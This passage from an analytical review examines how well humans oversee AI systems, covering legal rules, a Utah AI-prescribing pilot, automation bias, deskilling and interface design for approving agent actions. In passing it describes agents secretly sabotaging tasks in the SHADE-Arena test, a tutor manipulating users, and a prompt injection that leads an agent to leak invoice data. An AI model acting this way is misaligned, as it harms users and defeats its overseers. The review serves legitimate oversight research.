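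Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for vague claims of human involvement that make a system sound safer than it is. They draw on Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid accountability for the harm. On this view, a nominal overseer can be worse than none, because an agency that had to defend the algorithm without pointing to an overseer might not have bought it. Crootof and colleagues quote another article that calls such an overseer "ornamental".

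Legally, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful. Britain's data protection regulator insists on this, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities also rule out token involvement and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The clerk in the example would probably not exempt the lender from Article 22.

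The standard is hard to enforce. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* objects that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review after a decision. A regulator can check a clerk's job description, but not whether the clerk was thinking. The lender's records would help a little, because if the clerk never overturns a decision, *c* and *f* are both zero and the final error rate equals the program's. A few overturned decisions prove little either way, since an accurate program gives a careful clerk little to correct. The regulator could learn more by having the lender slip in some applications with known errors and count how many the clerk catches.

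The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments to EU digital laws, would change Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of situations in which they are permitted, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. That could weaken the incentive to hire a nominal human reviewer, because lenders would gain less from pretending their decisions weren't automated. It would also give applicants a weaker starting point when they object. In May 2026, the law firm Legance described the GDPR reform as being in stalemate. The AI Act's oversight requirement, in Article 14, is separate.

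### Oversight that loosens by stages in Utah

A deployer can choose a level of human review between permanent review and none. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecommunications, defence and banking. They suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the authority an organisation gives to AI should match the checks around it, because too few checks are dangerous and too many create needless friction. A deployer could apply this by starting with close review and relaxing it as evidence accumulates.

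In October, Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that Utah had allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. In an earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, the AI could only renew prescriptions that a doctor had already written (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026).

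The patient, who must be an adult, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments, all of them applied to the skin, and does not handle severe acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
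2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. A physician then reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case in which the patient has a side effect or the system refers the case to a human.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives shorter intervals, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written state approval to move to the next stage.

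A human is in the loop only in the first stage, when a reviewer can stop a wrong prescription before the patient uses it. In later stages, reviewers can stop a treatment only after the patient has started it. That is a reasonable tradeoff for faster access to a mild acne cream. The same schedule would be reckless in an emergency department, where a review at the end of the week would come too late to help someone having a heart attack.

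The conditions for moving on are weaker evidence than they sound. If a treatment seriously harmed 3% of patients, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no such harm among the first 100. With 500 patients, there would be the same chance of missing a harm that affects 0.6%. Agreement with physicians may also overstate the system's accuracy, because physicians who see its recommendation before forming their own view may be inclined to accept it. Nolla already reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, so the system could still pass if agreement fell slightly.

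In the third stage, a 10% sample will miss most individual errors but may reveal a repeated one. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten of them contain the same mistake. A random sample of 100 has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten. But on average, no human would review the other nine unless the patient reported a side effect or the system referred the case.

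The pilot keeps some of the other human roles even when no one reviews each decision. Patients can message a physician at any time, so they have someone to question and a fallback if the system fails. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the system and bars the company's terms of service from excluding liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. A patient harmed in the third stage could therefore pursue a claim against the company, even though no physician had approved the prescription.

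Utah can relax only its own rules. Sara Gerke, one of the scholars who proposed reserving human review for appeals, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions under federal law, including whether the system is a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration must review. In *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, Vaidya (2026) called the programme controversial and reported that its three newest pilots could eventually provide medications and care plans without human review.

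About three months after Doctronic's pilot went live, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. But a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every prescription renewal, and the state did not yet have robust evidence that patients were better off.

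## How well do human overseers catch AI errors?

Whether human review reduces errors depends heavily on *c*, the share of an AI system's errors that the overseer corrects. Studies have found very different values of *c*. In one experiment with pictures of birds, people corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. In a test with a coding agent, paid testers stopped only 14% of the dangerous commands.

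### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The triage nurse knows that the program is usually right and that looking for reasons to disagree takes effort, so confirming the level it assigns is a sensible shortcut for most patients. The shortcut fails when the program is wrong, because an incorrect level 4 looks the same on the screen as a correct one. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the theory that people think either quickly, by rules of thumb, or slowly and deliberately. Routine decisions encourage quick thinking, and people do not easily switch to slow thinking mid-task.

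Anchoring depends on whether the nurse sees the program's rating before or after examining the patient. A nurse who examines the patient first might settle on level 2, see the program's rating of 4, and look again. A nurse who sees the 4 first is more likely to ask whether 4 is reasonable, and the normal vital signs make it seem so. That nurse never notices a disagreement that could have prompted a second look.

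People become less vigilant when errors are rare. If the program gets 2% of levels wrong and the nurse sees 50 patients in a shift, each shift has about one error. A nurse who misses it may not find out afterwards, in which case the shift feels as successful as if they had been careful.

An overseer who only monitors also loses track of the situation, which researchers call being "out of the loop". A nurse who watches a board instead of talking to the people in the waiting room knows only what the program has put there, and can miss that someone looks worse than an hour ago. The nurse then has to work out what is going on before stepping in. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which software developers became so distant from the code their AI agents wrote that they struggled to fix even simple problems.

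In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" that combines several of these effects:

1. Automation takes over the routine part of a job and leaves the operator to deal with the unusual cases.
2. The operator therefore gets less practice and knows less about what the system is doing.
3. Unusual cases demand more skill and awareness than routine ones.
4. The more the system can do, the less prepared the operator is when it fails.

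Mitchell and colleagues think that this applies to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Even if they are right, automation could be worthwhile. If a system's error rate falls from 10% to 1% while the overseer's catch rate falls from 50% to 25%, the share of outputs with an uncaught error still drops from 5% to 0.75%. The decline in oversight matters most when the remaining errors are the most serious ones.

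### Are people and AI better together?

The case for full automation drew on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by a small margin (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), and better than people alone by a much larger one (*g* = 0.64).

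The shortfall is an average of a gain where people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46) and a loss where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

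In the bird task, the error rate fell from 27% to 10%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. In the hotel review task, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. They did not test this, but it is plausible, since someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging the AI's advice.

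People working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone when they chose between fixed options, as in triage (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, they did slightly better than either alone (*g* = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation had no significant effect on average.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace, because results varied greatly between experiments and most experiments took place on the researchers' own platforms. Knowing whether the human or the AI performed better alone is more useful. As AI systems improve, they will outperform their overseers at more tasks.

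### What happens when people see the AI's answer?

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that is no longer near the frontier but is stronger than any model available to most of the earlier experiments. The 1,886 questions covered general knowledge, science, long texts and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The researchers recruited 420 people online, without selecting for expertise in the subjects, and had them answer without seeing the model's answers. Excluding one set of questions that was too easy for the model, the majority human answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's answer 68.9%.

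The model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could have added at most 8.9 percentage points to the model's accuracy. The best rule that Xu and colleagues tried, which compared how confident each side was, added 0.4 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

A separate group of 46 people then saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. They answered only questions on which the model was least confident. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 122 questions that Xu and colleagues kept for the final comparison.

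| | Without AI answers | With the AI's top two answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% |

Seeing the model's answers clearly helped people when the model was right. The smaller gain when it was wrong could be due to chance. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. On some questions the correct answer was the second suggestion, and people seem to have anchored on the first.

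Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. On average, however, the suggestions did not make people less accurate on the questions the model got wrong. People also did badly on those questions without help.

When raters could see the suggestions, they correctly answered 24.6% of the questions the model got wrong (*c*) and incorrectly answered 39.1% of those it got right (*f*). By the break-even formula, overseers with these rates improve on the model only if it is wrong more than 61% of the time. It was wrong on 62% of these questions, so the raters were slightly more accurate, at 38.3% against 37.7%. On easier questions, they would presumably make fewer errors where the model was right.

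Having people review only the outputs that a system marks as uncertain works only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In the study's conversations with possible deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Some of these conversations came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an AI agent does an ordinary job and may be secretly sabotaging it. The model judged 58% of the SHADE-Arena conversations correctly, and the human majority judged 42% correctly. About two-thirds contained sabotage, so calling every one suspicious would have been more accurate than either.

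People did better on a set of cases in which an AI tutor might be steering the user towards something unsafe. They were right 83% of the time, about as often as the model, but made different mistakes. They noticed when the tutor was trying to coax an email address out of someone, while the model detected suspicious links. Using both could improve accuracy, if somebody knew which cases to assign to each.

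Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into parts and hand over the parts it was unsure about. This did not improve the detection of deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model wrote sub-questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Even a careful overseer can miss an error if they see only what the AI system selects.

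Doctors or engineers working in their own field might do much better than these raters. But the model had shown some uncertainty on the questions used, and confident errors could be even harder to catch.

### Do people rely less on AI after seeing it fail?

Overseers could protect themselves by becoming more careful with a system that has made mistakes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 577 adults in the United States. Each participant watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

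The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and who did not mind the risk, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. People lowered their bids as failures increased, but by much less than the failures seemed to justify. They may have doubted their own ability to write a good prompt, which would have lowered all the bids.

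Average bids were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more. The result matters because AI systems often fail at tasks that people find easy, and overseers need to learn which ones.

Participants in this experiment always found out which diagrams were wrong. The triage nurse often does not find out about errors, so those errors cannot make the nurse more careful.

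### Do doctors get worse without the AI?

Some of the best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors' unaided work changed after four Polish centres began using such a tool in late 2021, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The centres used the tool on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

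In about the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unaided examinations, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. Detection rates also fell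 most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if chance had raised the earlier rates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

In the same study, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is below their unaided rate before the tool was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. Since trials have found that these tools raise detection, one explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that exposure to AI had made the doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, and that the same effect may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier trials. The study did not include similar centres that went without AI in those months, which would have helped to test these explanations.

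Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues consider it unlikely that the skills of such experienced doctors would change much in a few months. They suspect that people used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. If so, the drop might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill would be.

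*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of an AI tool. It counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
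| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the tool, and neither group was significantly worse after losing it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer detection, calls the Polish and Norwegian results inconsistent, but both could be right. The Norwegian measure excludes the smallest polyps, which may be the ones an inattentive doctor misses. The Norwegian doctors also gave up the tool altogether, whereas the Polish doctors knew it would be back within days. The Norwegian result is also uncertain enough to allow for a fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors. Both studies compared results over time without a control group, so neither can settle whether the tool causes deskilling.

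### Do developers check what coding agents do?

Coding agents write software and run commands on the user's computer. Many ask for permission before each risky step, so users answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show whether they review requests carefully, because most requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they are willing to say no. Plans come up less often than permission requests and concern something the user cares about.

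Anthropic also measured how often people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with repeated approvals wearing down attention.

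An automated check, which uses a second AI system to review each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review to the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89% to just under 90%.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default in its product, and the test has gaps that favour that conclusion. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers whose files are at risk. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated check refused, and without that figure nobody can tell whether either kind of review was worth the interruptions. Even so, the testers caught only 14% of the dangerous commands, so developers with more at stake could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

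Inattention is only one reason overseers miss errors. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the agent's request for approval gave too little information for an informed decision. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what it will do, so even an alert developer could approve it and lose their files. Such reports show how oversight fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because few people write a report when nothing goes wrong.

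Developers who let a coding agent act without approving each step may still be supervising it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and interrupting it. It is unknown whether they catch more errors this way, because the number of interruptions does not show how many were needed.

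### Does oversight legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green argues that people cannot reliably check an algorithm's output, and that requiring them to do so helps government agencies adopt flawed algorithms by making the algorithms look safe. He wants agencies to show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

The evidence from permission requests supports Green's claim about what people can do. Green's claim about agencies is harder to establish because it depends on what they would have done without an oversight rule. Michigan's unemployment agency let MIDAS accuse people of fraud with no human review, so agencies sometimes use flawed systems even without an overseer to make them acceptable. Green's proposal is sound either way, since an agency that relies on a human check should know whether it works.

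The main reply to Green is that people do oversee AI well under some conditions. The bird experiment suggests that overseers should be good at the task without the AI, preferably better than the AI. They can also help if they notice different things from the AI, as the raters did with the manipulative tutors. The triage nurse might meet both conditions when a patient looks grey and frightened, which the program cannot see.

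Checking also has to be easier than redoing the work. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped when they pointed people to the relevant passage in a long text, where people could quickly check the answer. When checking was tedious, people tended to use wrong suggestions as a shortcut. Giving overseers fewer, more important decisions probably helps too, judging by how often developers reject plans, though many of those rejections may have been about taste rather than safety.

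Less evidence supports training. All the Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. This experience may have protected them, but the trial had no comparison group that learned with AI from the start. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the task without AI, rotate between jobs and practise judging AI outputs critically. Research on automation and human attention supports many of these measures separately, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on people who supervise AI agents.

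A course on the weaknesses of AI is unlikely to be enough. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, point out that knowing that models make things up is different from catching a fabrication in one's own work under time pressure. They cite a review of 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which tested what people could do. They also cite research suggesting that the ability to work with AI differs from the ability to do the same task alone, so a hospital cannot assume that its best nurses will be its best overseers.

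Overseers are hard to test because they can score well by copying the AI. If the program gets 80% of the test cases right, a nurse who confirms everything scores 80%. By Peh and colleagues' model, a nurse who can handle half of the cases properly and copies the program on the rest scores 90%. In a short test, chance variation can easily hide that ten-point difference. A hospital would learn more from cases that the program gets wrong, mixed with enough cases it gets right that a nurse could not pass by rejecting everything.

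## How does interface design affect oversight and the sense of responsibility?

A hospital can change its triage screen more easily than it can change its nurses. What the screen shows, and when, affects how many of the program's errors the nurses catch. It may also affect how responsible they feel for the errors they miss.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If seeing a level 4 makes the nurse more likely to choose level 4, the screen could hide the program's level until the nurse has chosen one. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, meaning a feature that makes people think before they can continue. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three such features with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some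 participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

People who saw a wrong suggestion immediately nearly always missed the right ingredient, although half of them would probably have found it alone. Forced reflection recovered a little under half of that loss. It did not improve overall accuracy, because people who thought harder also rejected more good suggestions. Judging from the figures, they were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. Forced reflection is therefore worthwhile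 if the AI's errors do more harm than the person's.

The figures combine results for the three features, so they do not show that deciding first works best. But Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation only after they had made an initial decision themselves.

### Explanations and confidence displays

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad, as many designers had hoped. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations added no significant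 gain over showing the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Adding an explanation for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure did not significantly improve accuracy either.

The triage program's explanation had the same weakness. It listed normal vital signs and no chest pain, which were both true and supported level 4, but it did not mention that some heart attacks cause no chest pain. A nurse who checked each reason would have found nothing wrong and might have trusted the level more.

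Explanations, like suggestions, can help when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. A highlighted line in a patient's record can make checking that easy, but a list of the factors behind a risk score usually doesn't, because the nurse would have to redo the assessment to know whether the program weighed them properly.

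Less is known about what confidence displays contribute. Bansal and colleagues compared explanations with a screen that already showed the AI's confidence, so their comparison does not measure the effect of showing it. Confidence displays also do not warn reviewers when the AI is confident but wrong, and reviewing only uncertain cases misses the same errors.

### Forced reflection on an AI's plan

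The meal experiment used single answers from a simulated AI. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forced reflection on longer work. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had produced for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted flaw, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second had to say what would happen if a key step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

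People who identified assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted it most often, but neither group differed reliably from the group that just clicked. When the researchers adjusted for the task and for participants' traits, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group that just clicked. Ghosh and colleagues still recommend asking about assumptions, but that recommendation is hard to rely on because two analyses of the same data pointed in opposite directions.

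Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, even though those questions didn't measurably help them. Ghosh and colleagues also note that people in the meal experiment tended to find the most effective features frustrating. A company that chooses its interface by asking users what they like could therefore end up with a less effective one. Adding friction doesn't always help either. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give to language models, cites findings that forcing people to reflect can make automation bias worse in some settings.

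### Approval prompts

An approval prompt usually describes only the agent's next step, which can look harmless even when the whole sequence is not. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

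Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions on such requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
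| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice case, the volunteer could read in the summary that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but had to notice that the user had forbidden this. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Summarising that information added an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this further gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7.

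At work, far fewer than half of all requests are unsafe. Suppose ten in every 1,000 are. At the rates in the table, replacing the shortest prompt with the fullest would stop about three more unsafe actions per 1,000 requests, but people would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests and spend nearly five more hours reading. They would probably catch a smaller share of the unsafe requests than the volunteers did, because they would see them so rarely. The fullest prompt is worth using for payments and deletions, but not for every file an agent opens.

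The summaries in this experiment were always correct. In a separate test, the monitoring software that would have to write them detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the software blocked actions on its own, the rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. Software that can write a good warning therefore often doesn't need the person's answer, and the person is most useful where the user's instructions are ambiguous.

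### Summaries of what an agent did

People who review an agent's work afterwards face a long record of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of review, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked a web-browsing agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

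The second study compared ways of summarising the record. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because the designs were tested on different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

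The third study added the list to the full record and used runs by an agent based on GPT-5. With the list, participants judged 77% of answers correctly, against 73% without it, not a meaningful difference in so small a study. When they correctly spotted an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the list and 271 without it. But they were also more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the list and 3.6 without it. The list relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem by building their summaries from a separate record of what the agent did.

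Greater confidence without greater accuracy is dangerous because confident people stop looking for errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with silent defects. They often missed the defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that making an agent's actions visible does not ensure oversight, and suggests showing how the agent's current behaviour relates to what the user asked for.

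### Stop and undo controls

Noticing an error helps only if the overseer can do something about it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that several participants wanted to go back to the step where the agent had gone wrong, change it and continue from there. When the agent asked for approval, some wanted to propose an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting. The researchers did not test either control.

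An undo button could do more good than another warning. If users can restore a deleted file, they only need to notice the loss in time, rather than recognise the dangerous command in advance. But an agent cannot take back an email that someone has read. Designers could therefore reserve approval prompts for irreversible actions and let the agent carry out the rest with a good undo function. Fewer prompts would also cause less fatigue.

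### The drone experiment

An interface can also prevent errors by taking options away. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the overseer's sense of responsibility. They recruited 274 participants online, who each watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone. Ten seconds before the end of each video, a sound and highlighted readings warned of a critical situation, such as a failing battery or strong wind. Six possible actions then appeared, such as flying higher or landing immediately. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all, and then learned whether the drone had crashed.

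A simulated AI greyed out the actions it did not recommend, leaving six, four, two or one selectable, depending on the participant's group. In each of the first nine situations, exactly one action could save the drone, and the AI always left it available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that they, the system and its developer were each responsible for that crash.

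The one-action group felt less responsible than the others, while people with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six. The one-action group also felt that it had contributed less to the crash and understood it less well. Blame assigned to the developer did not differ between the groups. According to the paper's abstract, neither did blame assigned to the AI, but the results include a difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

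Only the one-action group also decided more accurately, which was almost inevitable because its single option was always right in the nine situations that counted. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that people with one action felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful than those with two or six. These differences grew over the ten rounds, which suggests that a short experiment may understate how a one-action screen would affect someone who uses it all year.

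### Safety, responsibility and pseudo-choices

An overseer who has only one option can neither correct the AI nor wrongly overrule it, so the system is in effect fully automated. Its final error rate is the same as the AI's, as with the clerk who confirms every loan refusal. If the drone's AI had been wrong in one situation out of ten, the one-action group would have crashed one drone in ten, however alert its members were.

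Removing options from the overseer makes the system safer if the AI is more reliable than the overseer, but it also removes the overseer's grounds for feeling responsible. As a compromise, Faas and colleagues suggest removing bad options while leaving a meaningful choice. In their experiment, this preserved the sense of responsibility but did not significantly improve accuracy. They ask whether the law should require human oversight at all when the safest design leaves the overseer nothing to decide.

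A company could exploit the result by adding a second option just to keep the overseer feeling responsible. Faas and colleagues call such options pseudo-choices and argue that they should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight. In the drone task, rejecting every action was a pseudo-choice because it could not save the drone. On a triage screen, a pseudo-choice might be a button to override level 4 that opens a form taking five minutes to fill in while eleven patients wait.

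People cannot reliably recognise a pseudo-choice by how it feels. No participant could have prevented the tenth crash, yet the groups with several actions felt more responsible for it than the one-action group, whose view was more accurate. Similarly, a nurse may feel guilty about missing a heart attack without having had a fair chance to catch it, so a hospital should not treat that guilt as a sign that its oversight works.

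The experiment has limits that matter for a hospital. A simulated crash harms nobody, and the participants were novices. They also saw the AI's support work perfectly nine times before it failed, whereas a nurse would already have seen it make mistakes. Participants did not rate the responsibility of the organisation that deployed the drone, although in practice that organisation decides how much choice its overseers have. The study measured how responsible people felt after a crash, so it cannot show whether people who feel more responsible pay closer attention.

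### Proposals for overseeing agents

Mitchell and colleagues list many measures to support people who oversee AI agents. Their position paper includes no tests, but other researchers have run experiments relevant to several of the measures.

| Measure | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer records a view before seeing the AI's | Meal experiment, which pooled this with two other features | Better when the AI was wrong, no gain overall |
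| Prompts ask what an approval assumes | Ghosh and colleagues | Contradictory |
| Agent waits for verification before a consequential step | Hossain and colleagues | Fuller prompts let fewer unsafe actions through, but people refused more harmless ones |
| Software checks actions first | Anthropic's test with dangerous commands | Blocked 89% of them, false alarms not reported |

None of these tests followed overseers for weeks, so they don't show whether people would eventually click through a reflection prompt as quickly as they click through an approval.

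Other measures on the list have less direct support. Mitchell and colleagues propose letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together, so that the overseer can judge related actions at once. They also propose that deployers monitor the overseers. An overseer's attention may be fading if review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or if the overseer disagrees with the agent less and less over a shift. But overseers also get faster with experience, and they have less reason to disagree as the agent improves. Planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the agent's output is more informative because a missed one is direct evidence of a lapse.

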